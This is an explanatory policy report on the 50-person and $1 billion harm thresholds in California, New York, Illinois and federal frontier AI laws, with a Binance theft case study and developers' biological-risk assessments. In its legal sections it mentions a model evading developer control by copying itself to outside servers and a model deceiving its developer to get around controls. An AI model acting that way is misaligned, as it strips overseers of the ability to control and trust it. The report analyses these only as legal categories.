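# Whether numeric harm thresholds help or hinder frontier AI risk assessment

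## What harm thresholds are and how they entered US law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires the companies that build the most powerful AI models to assess "catastrophic risk", which it defines with two numbers. A risk is catastrophic if a company's work on a model could foreseeably contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. New York and Illinois have since copied this definition almost word for word, and two drafts of a federal law reuse its figures.

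A harm threshold is a number of casualties or dollars of damage above which a possible event counts as catastrophic in law. In California, the threshold helps determine which risks SB 53 requires large developers to assess and report. A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and must summarize the results of those assessments when it releases a new model. About every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. If a catastrophic risk materializes, the resulting harm is a "critical safety incident", which the developer must report within 15 days. A foreseeable accident that would injure 45 people and damage little property is outside the definition of catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not require anyone to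 assess it, however likely it is.

A fixed number may improve the assessment of risk from frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) because everyone knows where the line is. It may also get in the way, because legislators need a basis for choosing the number, and developers then have to judge whether a harm that has never happened would fall above or below it.

### Harm, coverage and capability thresholds

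The same laws contain other numbers that have nothing to do with casualties, and it is easy to run them together.

A coverage threshold decides which developers or models a law applies to. SB 53 applies to any "frontier developer", a company that trains a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to a "large" frontier developer, one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Both figures measure a company's resources, so a company far above both can still sell a harmless model.

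A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model's developer applies stronger safeguards. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they define and assess such thresholds, which may have several tiers, but lets each developer decide where to set them. A company might decide that a model reaches the threshold once it can guide someone with ordinary laboratory training through making a known pathogen. In practice, the capability threshold stands in for the harm threshold, because the company can test for that ability before release, when there has been no attack and there are no victims to count.

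Writers on these laws often say "threshold" and rely on context to show which kind they mean. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, calls the Illinois "threshold definitions" materially identical to those of the other two states. It is referring to the coverage thresholds, and it discusses the harm threshold of 50 people or $1 billion separately. Legislators also treat the two kinds differently. The California Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the coverage definitions. According to the department's page, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, it must consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards. The harm threshold is not among the definitions it reviews.

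### Severity, probability and two kinds of legal test

Any risk has a severity (how bad the event would be) and a probability (how likely it is). Assessors can combine these in more than one way, and their choice changes which models look dangerous.

One way to measure risk is expected harm, the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. Another is exceedance probability, the chance that the harm is greater than a chosen number. If X is the number of people killed or seriously injured and the chosen number is 50, this is written P(X > 50). Flood engineers often use exceedance probability. A "hundred-year flood" is a water level with a 1 percent chance of being exceeded in any given year.

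Take three imaginary models, each with a single way of going wrong:

| Model | Chance in a year | People killed or seriously injured | Expected harm (people) | Chance of more than 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 100 | 40 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | 1 in 1,000 | 60 | 0.06 | 1 in 1,000 |
| C | 1 in 1,000 | 600,000 | 600 | 1 in 1,000 |

C is by far the worst by expected harm, and A is worse than B. If we measure exceedance probability instead, A presents no risk and B and C are equal, even though C would harm ten thousand times as many people as B. Both measures are defensible. Expected harm treats many small accidents as equivalent to one huge one, which some people think is wrong for catastrophes. Exceedance probability only takes into account whether an event's harm crosses the threshold.

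The SB 53 definition looks like a test of exceedance probability without a number for the probability. It sets the harm threshold at more than 50 people but requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material", which leaves unclear whether a 1-in-1,000 chance is material.

In legal terms, the definition combines a rule ("more than 50 people") with a standard ("foreseeable and material"), and anyone who applies it needs both. The legislature fixes a rule's test in advance, as with a speed limit that drivers can read on a sign. A standard, such as the duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves more for a judge or official to decide afterwards, using the facts of the case.

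### How the figures developed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), written by State Senator Scott Wiener, was the first prominent attempt, and it defined "critical harm" without a casualty figure. For weapons, the definition required "mass casualties", a term the bill's definitions did not explain. For cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and for crimes that a model commits with limited human oversight, it required either mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also covered other grave harms "of comparable severity". The bill adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation every year from 2026, which the later definitions do not do, so the $1 billion in SB 53 will slowly shrink in real terms.

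SB 1047 would have required much more of developers than its successors do. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to be able to shut their models down and to hire an outside auditor every year. Both houses passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected to a solution not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then convened a panel of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on June 17, 2025.

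By then several states were working on narrower bills. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described a shift after SB 1047 toward transparency and away from liability, and named California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a Michigan bill as the three most significant. These bills replaced "mass casualties" with a count of people.

New York's legislature finished first, passing the State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) in June. The act kept SB 1047's term "critical harm" but defined it as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages. It also kept the strongest part of SB 1047, a ban on deploying a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

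SB 53 started with nearly the same thresholds. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on July 16, 2025, *SB 53* (2025), gives them as more than 100 people or more than $1 billion. (Exactly 100 victims would have counted in New York but not in California.) By September, legislators had lowered the number of people to 50. In a second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), the same committee listed the changes legislators had made in the meantime to answer the bill's opponents. Almost all of them made the bill less demanding. Legislators removed outside audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue test for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. Halving the number of victims made the bill broader, because more events meet the definition, but the list neither includes that change nor gives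 a reason for it.

Both analyses also misdescribe the figure in their opening summaries, as 100 "deaths" and 50 "deaths", although the definitions they later give count serious injuries too. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* makes the opposite mistake, mentioning serious injuries but omitting deaths. The difference matters because many kinds of attack injure far more people than they kill, so a threshold of 50 deaths would be a good deal higher than California's.

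Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, his signing statement presented the law as a blueprint for other states, and New York used it as one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, but only with significant changes to bring it closer to California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Those changes came in a separate bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026. It repealed the 2025 text and replaced it with a version that changes "critical harm" to "catastrophic risk", sets the thresholds at more than fifty people or more than one billion dollars, and drops the ban on deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk. According to the law firm Morrison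 Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois adopted California's thresholds of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. At least two other Illinois bills used 100 people instead. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* set the threshold for critical harm at 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damages, and another bill referred to a "critical risk" to more than 100 people. SB 315 passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. The history in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows no House amendment, so the Senate's definition reached the governor unchanged. JB Pritzker signed the bill on July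 6, 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) quotes him as saying that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation".

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' definitions of catastrophic risk "virtually identical". The Illinois law and the amended New York law take effect on January 1, 2027, although large developers in Illinois have until 2028 to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. Other states may follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as signs of an emerging consensus on frontier AI rules.

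On July 23, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, with four colleagues from both parties. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives the harm threshold as "50+ deaths or serious injuries, or $1B+ in property damage", which leaves unclear whether exactly 50 would count. The bill would let officials raise the coverage thresholds by regulation, but the summary mentions no such power over the harm threshold. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties of their own on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and the summary cites the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of such statutes. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it does not pass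 before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The most recent text is a confidential draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been showing to members of Congress. Politico published it on October 16, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damages. A Bloomberg report, published in Deccan Chronicle as *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), gives the same two figures. Anthropic confirmed the draft and said it reflected proposals the company had been making to lawmakers since June.

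| Law or bill | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (August 2024) | "Mass casualties", no number | At least $500 million (no dollar test for weapons) | Dead after the governor's veto |
| RAISE Act, New York, as passed (June 2025) | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Repealed and replaced in March 2026 |
| SB 53, California, July 2025 version | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | An earlier draft of the enacted law |
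| SB 53, California, as enacted (September 2025) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | In force |
| RAISE Act, New York, as amended (March 2026) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Law, effective January 1, 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois (July 2026) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Law, effective January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, federal (July 2026) | 50+ (sponsors' summary) | $1B+ (sponsors' summary) | Pending in a House committee |
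| Anthropic's draft, federal (October 2026) | More than 50 (press reports) | More than $1 billion (press reports) | A draft for lawmakers |

The figures have hardly changed since SB 53 was enacted, but their legal effect differs between texts. In SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, the harm threshold helped determine whether a company could release a model at all. In the three surviving state laws, it determines what a company must write about and report. Federal proposals could turn the threshold California set for disclosure into one for government intervention. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Anthropic's draft would make the same two figures a condition of any blocking order.

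### Who is for and against

Hardly anyone has campaigned for or against the number itself. People take positions on whole bills, and their views on the threshold have to be inferred from those positions, with some caution. Three advocacy groups, Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, sponsored SB 53. Anthropic and a coalition of civil society, labor and AI safety groups supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), opposed it unless it was amended further, though the committee that recorded these positions warned that some might be out of date after the last amendments. In *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), the CCIA objected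 to the breadth of SB 1047 and attributed its veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. Safety advocates disagree about how satisfied to be with the result. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California's law is too weak to be a national standard. *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reports that the company faced a backlash when its draft leaked. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls that draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which uses practically the same figures. Lawyers who advise developers have mostly been interested in uniformity. Morrison Foerster's main observation about New York's move to the California model is that it could make it easier to comply in several states.

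## How the legal definition works, clause by clause

The California Legislature defined catastrophic risk in one long sentence, followed by a few exclusions. A risk has to satisfy every part of that sentence, so a lawyer would check each part separately. The casualty threshold is only one part, and in some cases it is the easiest to satisfy.

### Foreseeable, material, and partly the developer's doing

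The definition begins with a "foreseeable and material risk" from a frontier developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. Those activities cover much more than selling a product. A company that lets only its own staff run a model is still using it, and a company whose weak security lets thieves copy a model may have created a risk through storage alone.

SB 53 defines neither "foreseeable" nor "material". In ordinary legal usage, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position could have anticipated it, and material if it is significant enough to matter. Neither word has a probability attached, so which risks a developer must assess depends partly on whether "material" refers only to likelihood or also to severity. Suppose a developer estimates that each year its model has a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to ten million deaths,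 and a one-in-twenty chance of contributing to 51 serious injuries. Both harms are above the threshold. If only likelihood counts, the developer could dismiss the ten million deaths as too remote, even though they amount to 10 expected deaths a year, about four times the 2.55 expected injuries. If severity also counts, the developer has to assess both risks.

Legislators wrote in the act's opening findings that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", which supports taking severity into account. Findings help a court interpret a law but don't impose duties, so a developer that ignored very unlikely disasters could still argue that it had complied.

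The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies the words "foreseeable and material" and gives no probability for them either. Another of the bill's definitions does involve probability. The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside verifiers to judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifiers would have to consider the probability and size of both, but the bill leaves them to decide how to measure benefits and disasters on the same scale.

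The developer's activity must also "materially contribute" to the harm, but it does not have to be the only cause or even the main one. A terrorist who releases a pathogen is the main cause of the deaths, but the company whose model helped the terrorist may have contributed materially. SB 53 has no test for how much contribution is enough. A developer could ask whether the attack would have failed without the model, or only whether the model made success more likely. The first question is stricter, so developers who ask it will find fewer catastrophic risks.

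### Counting people, dollars and incidents

"More than 50 people" means at least 51 dead or seriously injured in total, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries are enough. The definition counts harm to people and damage to property separately, so an accident that seriously injured 40 people and destroyed $900 million worth of buildings would meet neither threshold. SB 53 does not define "serious injury", so it may be unclear whether a chemical leak that put hundreds of people in hospital for one night would qualify.

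The dollar figure covers "damage to, or loss of, property", whether tangible or intangible. Intangible property plausibly includes bank balances, cryptocurrency and valuable data, but many economic losses are harder to classify as property. If a cyberattack closed a port for a week, ruined cargo would count, but the port's lost business probably would not unless a court interpreted property broadly. A separate section of the act excludes lost equity value, so a $5 billion fall in a company's market value after an attack would not count toward the threshold.

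All of this harm has to arise from "a single incident". SB 53 doesn't define that term either, so whether the harm meets the threshold can depend on how a developer divides up events. California's sentence also has no comma before "arising from a single incident", so a reader could apply the phrase to property alone and add up deaths over many incidents. That reading is weak, because the list of things the model must have done depends on the same phrase, and deaths would then count whatever the model had done. The FRONTIER Act includes the comma, which makes it clearer that the phrase also applies to harm to people.

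### What the model must have done

The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things. This part of the definition took its final form late, when legislators merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The merged definition depends on the kind of event as well as its size, so a disaster that kills thousands of people can fall outside it.

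The weapons clause covers "expert-level assistance" with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It applies even if a person is in charge throughout. SB 53 does not specify whose expertise sets the level, though presumably the clause excludes help that any chemistry student could give.

The no-supervision clause covers a model that acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The model's conduct must be either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. The comparison with a human lets the clause apply even though a model cannot be guilty of a crime. But these crimes usually depend on what the offender intended, and SB 53 offers no way to decide what a model intended. The list of crimes also omits arson, kidnapping and money laundering.

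The control clause covers a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, even if the conduct is not a crime. For example, the clause would apply if a model copied itself to outside servers against its instructions and 51 people were seriously injured as a result.

There is a large gap between the weapons clause and the no-supervision clause. Suppose a hostile group uses a model to plan and run an attack on a power grid, directing its work at every stage, and 200 hospital patients die in the blackout. A cyberattack is not one of the four kinds of weapon. Humans supervised the model, and it did not evade anyone's control. The risk of such an attack is therefore not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, although the death toll is four times the threshold. The same Assembly committee warned in its analysis of the bill that state-sponsored groups could use AI in large-scale attacks on power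 grids.

The FRONTIER Act closes much of this gap by adding "cyber weapon" to the weapons clause, which has no exception for attacks that humans supervise. How much it closes depends on what counts as a cyber weapon, which the bill does not define. A program written to destroy a power station's turbines would surely count, but it is less clear whether a convincing fake email or a script that uses a stolen password would.

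The bill also replaces California's "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available", so the test is whether people could get the help elsewhere rather than how good it is. A model's clumsy but unpublished tip for stabilizing a nerve agent might satisfy the federal clause but not California's. An excellent summary of published papers would probably fail both, because California separately excludes public information.

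Read literally, the federal wording could exclude help from any model that a company releases to everyone, because that help is then publicly available. The sponsors can hardly have meant that. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the clause as covering help "not otherwise publicly available", meaning help that people could not get from another source. It would be worth adding the word "otherwise" to the bill itself.

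### The exclusions

SB 53 excludes some risks that otherwise meet every part of the definition. A risk from information that a model outputs doesn't count if people can already find that information, in substantially similar form, from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose model trained on broad data, whether frontier or smaller). Without the quoted words, each developer could cite a rival's chatbot as proof that the information was already public, and the exclusion would grow with every release. The exclusion also applies only to information. A model that looks at photographs of a failed experiment and explains what went wrong is arguably giving help that no textbook contains, even if every fact it relies on is in print.

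Another exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government, such as a military operation that uses a frontier model. It does not extend to state or foreign governments. The definition also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This exclusion adds little because the main sentence already requires a material contribution, though it may reassure companies whose models run inside other firms' products.

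According to the Assembly committee, the exclusions for public information, federal activity and equity were among the concessions to the bill's opponents. The FRONTIER Act repeats all three exclusions.

### The duties that depend on the definition

SB 53 uses the term "catastrophic risk" to set the content of six duties.

| Duty | Who must comply | What the definition determines |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Which risks the company's capability thresholds, safeguards and outside assessments must address |
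| Transparency report for a new model | All frontier developers, but only large ones must cover risk | Which assessments and results a large developer must summarize |
| Reports on internal use | Large frontier developers | Which assessments the company must summarize for the Office of Emergency Services |
| Ban on false or misleading statements | All frontier developers | Which statements about risk the ban covers, apart from a large developer's claims about following its framework |
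| Critical safety incident reports | All frontier developers | Two of the four kinds of incident |
| Whistleblower protection | All frontier developers | Which dangers an employee can report with protection |

A large developer must follow the framework it publishes, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but they do not face that civil penalty because the section on penalties covers only large developers.

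A developer must report four kinds of incident. One is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Another is a model deceiving the developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the episode shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The other two are a death or bodily injury after someone tampers with or steals a model, and a death or bodily injury after a developer loses control of one. These last two have no threshold of 50 people.

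The whistleblower protections use their own version of the definition, which refers to foundation models rather than frontier models, so an employee of a frontier developer can also raise concerns about the company's smaller models. The protections cover employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the act or that a catastrophic risk from its work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety.

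That last condition fits badly with the dollar threshold. An employee who believes that a model could steal $2 billion from a bank may well have identified a catastrophic risk, but it is much less clear that such a theft would endanger public health or safety. Unless the company had also broken the act, the employee might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

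The definition also limits cities and counties, because SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since January 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

The FRONTIER Act would impose more requirements using nearly the same definition. Large developers would need a yearly outside audit, and frontier developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The sponsors' summary lists no whistleblower protection.

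### A test case: the Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves took cryptocurrency worth about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI and the Secret Service blamed a North Korean hacking group known as TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies this (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). The theft is a useful test of the definition because the loss was far above $1 billion and the attackers used an AI tool as part of the attack. No authority has ruled on whether the theft meets either text, so what follows is this report's own analysis.

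Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, gives Binance's account of the theft. In June, an engineer on the team that runs the company's wallets clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered programming tool. (The engineer had been trying to install an AI coding tool, according to Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*.) Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but by then the attackers knew who worked on the wallets. In September they posed as recruiters, interviewed another engineer for a fake job, and persuaded him to download an "assignment" containing malware.

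AI came in on October 20. Through that engineer's computer, the attackers reached one of Binance's internal AI tools and used it to break into two more employees' computers. One of those computers held a token for deploying software on Binance's systems. Nine days later, the attackers logged on to the other one, deployed their own software with the stolen credentials, and ran a script that began emptying the wallets. Five wallets sent out more than 233 million XRP within four minutes.

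This example assumes that the AI tool ran on a frontier model, since neither text applies otherwise. Any duty to assess or report the risk would fall on the company that trained the model. Binance would have no duties merely for using the model.

The loss is clearly above the threshold. Cryptocurrency is intangible property, and its owners lost it. Constantin reports that about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted by November 3, but even excluding all of that, the loss is about $3.45 billion. Binance has promised to cover its customers' losses, which changes who bears the loss without reducing it. The preparations took five months, but the money was stolen in one attack, so it is natural to call this a single incident.

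Foreseeability and material contribution are more open to argument. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the cybersecurity company Cybore, called this the first large incident on public record in which attackers turned a victim's own AI tools against it. A developer might argue that nobody could have foreseen it, but that argument would be much less convincing after a second such theft. Segal also pointed out that the rest of the attack used familiar methods and that "none of it required a model." Still, the AI tool helped the attackers reach both of the computers they used in the final theft. That looks like a material contribution if the definition requires only that a model helped. If it requires that the theft would have been impossible without the model, the answer depends on whether the attackers had another way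 in.

The case probably does not meet the conduct requirement. The weapons clause does not apply, since nobody made a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The theft was a cyberattack, but the no-supervision clause requires the model to have acted without meaningful human supervision, and people ran this operation from beginning to end. They invented the employer, chose the targets, logged on to the computers and started the script.

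There are two ways to argue the opposite. One is that only someone entitled to supervise the tool can provide the oversight, and nobody at Binance was supervising it while intruders used it. But the clause refers to "human" oversight and does not require the human to be authorized. The other argument considers only what the tool did on October 20. If the attackers gave it one broad instruction and it broke into both computers by itself, that step might count as an unsupervised cyberattack within a larger human one. The tool's logs would be important evidence of whether this happened. A court might also be sympathetic, because SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally in light of its purposes. Even so, describing the whole theft as the model's unsupervised conduct would be hard to justify.

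The control clause does not help much either. Binance lost control of its tool, but "evading" suggests that the model itself escaped its operators' control. Here outsiders took over the tool, and as far as anyone has reported, it did what they wanted.

Laundering the money doesn't change the result. Greig reports that the attackers, or launderers working for them, moved the funds through about 12,000 wallets. Tom Robinson, a co-founder of the blockchain analysis firm Elliptic, thought this was probably ordinary automation with human oversight, not an AI agent. Even if an agent had done it alone, the laundering itself would not count, because laundering is not on California's list of crimes.

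So the no-supervision clause probably puts the theft outside SB 53. If that is right, the model's developer would not have to report the theft as a catastrophic risk that had materialized, and large developers would not have to assess the chance of similar thefts, as long as they expect humans to direct them. A $1.1 billion theft could qualify if a model acted alone, even though the theft that probably doesn't qualify is nearly six times as large.

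The FRONTIER Act might give a different answer. Its no-supervision clause is nearly the same, so the question would be whether the incident falls under the weapons clause, which applies whether or not a human directs the AI. The attackers' malware might be a "cyber weapon", and using the AI tool to get into two more computers might count as helping with its "release". That is more plausible if the tool itself delivered malware to those computers than if it only exposed passwords. The help would also have to be "not publicly available". In one sense it clearly met that condition, because only Binance's staff were supposed to have access to the tool. But the sponsors' summary implies that the test is whether the attackers could have got equivalent help from ordinary hacking software, and they may well have been able to. The bill's text does not settle either point.

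## What developers do with the number when they assess a model

A company that wants to know whether its model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries usually starts with a threat scenario, an account of who might do the harm and how. It then works out what a model would need to be able to do to make that scenario more likely, and sets a capability threshold there. If tests show that the model has reached the threshold, or can't rule it out, the company adds safeguards. The figure of 50 people can only come in at the start, when the company decides which scenarios are serious enough to consider, because after that it relies on test scores.

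### Biological weapons at Anthropic

Anthropic has published enough about biological weapons for an outsider to follow each step. Its current policy is version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February when its most capable model was Claude Opus 4.6, gives detailed test results.

Anthropic starts from the plain meaning of "catastrophic risk" rather than the figures in SB 53. In a footnote to the policy, it says that the term covers harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and that it deals with legal definitions in separate documents.

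In the threat scenario, a person or small group with modest resources wants to commit mass murder and uses a model to help obtain a known pathogen. Anthropic gives priority to pathogens that could cause a pandemic. It cites estimates that COVID-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths and cost the world economy trillions of dollars to show how bad a biological disaster can get, but it doesn't estimate how many people would die in an attack that Claude had helped with. It adds that the share of the damage one could reasonably attribute to AI would depend on the case.

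A model reaches the capability threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and use them. It reaches a higher threshold, for novel weapons, if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. The policy limits this higher threshold to weapons whose consequences could be at least as bad as those of COVID-19. The low estimate of COVID-19 deaths, 7 million, is 140,000 times California's figure.

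To test for the lower threshold, Anthropic gave participants two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use the internet but not Anthropic's models, and another had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The group without Claude scored 25 percent, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent. That is about 2.5 times as much, below the threshold of 2.8 times that Anthropic had set.

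Opus 4 fell short, and all the participants ran into critical failures. But the 63 percent score had a margin of 13 points either way, and a score at the top of that range, 76 percent, would have been about three times the control group's. Anthropic decided it could no longer rule out the need for stronger safeguards, so it applied them. Later models passed the company's threshold of 0.8 on two long virology tasks, scoring 0.89 and 0.91. As of February, Anthropic had not repeated the planning trial for its strongest models. It applied the stronger safeguards to any model at least as capable as Opus 4 and reserved the expensive trial for weaker models whose status was in doubt.

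The safeguards include classifiers, which are programs that check requests and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. Anthropic also vets customers who need the blocks lifted, pays outsiders up to $45,000 for finding a way around the blocks, and guards against theft of the models. With these safeguards in place, it rated the risk "very low but not negligible" and kept its models on sale. By June, it had a stronger model to assess. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (2026), Anthropic treated the model as past the threshold for known weapons but short of the one for novel weapons, though it found the judgment on novel weapons much less clear than before.

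A capability threshold is a good proxy for risk only while the safeguards behind it are working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in filtering that Anthropic disclosed in its next risk report, in August. Turning the filters off didn't change what the models could do, so no capability test would have detected it.

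### From a test score back to a number of victims

Anthropic's steps go from a scenario to a safeguard without calculating a number of victims at the end. That calculation would require three estimates: the number of serious attempts terrorists make at a biological attack each year (N), the probability that each attempt succeeds (s), and the probability that a successful attack kills or seriously injures more than 50 people (q). The expected number of attacks above SB 53's casualty threshold is then N × s × q per year.

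As a made-up example, suppose there is one attempt every ten years (N = 0.1), each with a 1 percent chance of success, and a successful attack has a 90 percent chance of harming more than 50 people. That gives 0.0009 such attacks a year, or about one every 1,100 years. If a model made success 2.8 times as likely, the rate would rise to 0.00252 a year, or about one every 400 years. The model would add roughly a 1-in-600 chance of such an attack each year, and a developer would still have to decide whether that is "material".

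The bigger difficulty is that nobody knows the real values. A plan that scores 2.8 times as high is not necessarily 2.8 times as likely to work, and Anthropic says it is hard to tell from its test results how much a model would help a real attacker. It doesn't know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagree about how much hands-on laboratory knowledge matters, and the tests have to use safer stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. A model might also encourage more people to try, which would raise N, and a test of planning skill doesn't measure that.

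The exact legal figure hardly matters for pandemic pathogens. An attack that started a pandemic would harm more than 1,000 people, so q is about the same whether legislators choose 50, 100 or 1,000.

Anthropic considers chemical weapons a lower priority, partly because it thinks attackers would need many smaller attacks to reach catastrophic levels, which would give others a chance to detect them before they got that far. This is reasonable if a catastrophe has to be something like COVID-19, but if 51 serious injuries are enough, a single release of nerve agent in a crowded station could qualify.

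### What companies mean by severe or catastrophic harm

OpenAI now uses two definitions at once. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI explained that it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get enough attention, and that its safeguards also addressed many smaller harms. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the two figures are 40 and 200 times those in SB 53.

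The second definition is in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published on May 28, 2026 to meet its obligations under SB 53 and EU law. It uses California's numbers. But the older Preparedness Framework is still in force. OpenAI (2026) described it as "the foundation" of how the company manages the most serious risks when it announced the new framework, which notes that the older one may define catastrophic risk differently.

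OpenAI's version of the legal threshold also leaves out serious injuries, which the law counts, and refers to "greater than 50 fatalities." An attack that killed 20 people and maimed 500 would exceed SB 53's threshold but not OpenAI's version of it. The omission may be a slip, because OpenAI introduces the figures as examples and says elsewhere that its framework covers catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them. Even so, an employee who relied on this wording alone could wrongly exclude a scenario with many injuries and few deaths.

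In other ways the framework is broader than SB 53. Its cyber offense category includes help for human attackers, so it would cover a human-directed attack on a power grid, which California's no-supervision clause probably excludes. It also has a category for harmful manipulation, such as election interference, although OpenAI says its methods for assessing that are at an early stage. Some of this breadth may come from the EU rules, which the framework must also satisfy.

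OpenAI states the legal figures but sorts models into tiers that aren't defined by casualties or dollars. A model is in the second of three tiers for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic, in its threshold for novel weapons, compares its models with a world that has only the best models of 2023. OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from biological and chemical weapons, cyber offense and loss of control. When it can't rule out that a model has reached a new tier, it has sometimes treated the model as if it had.

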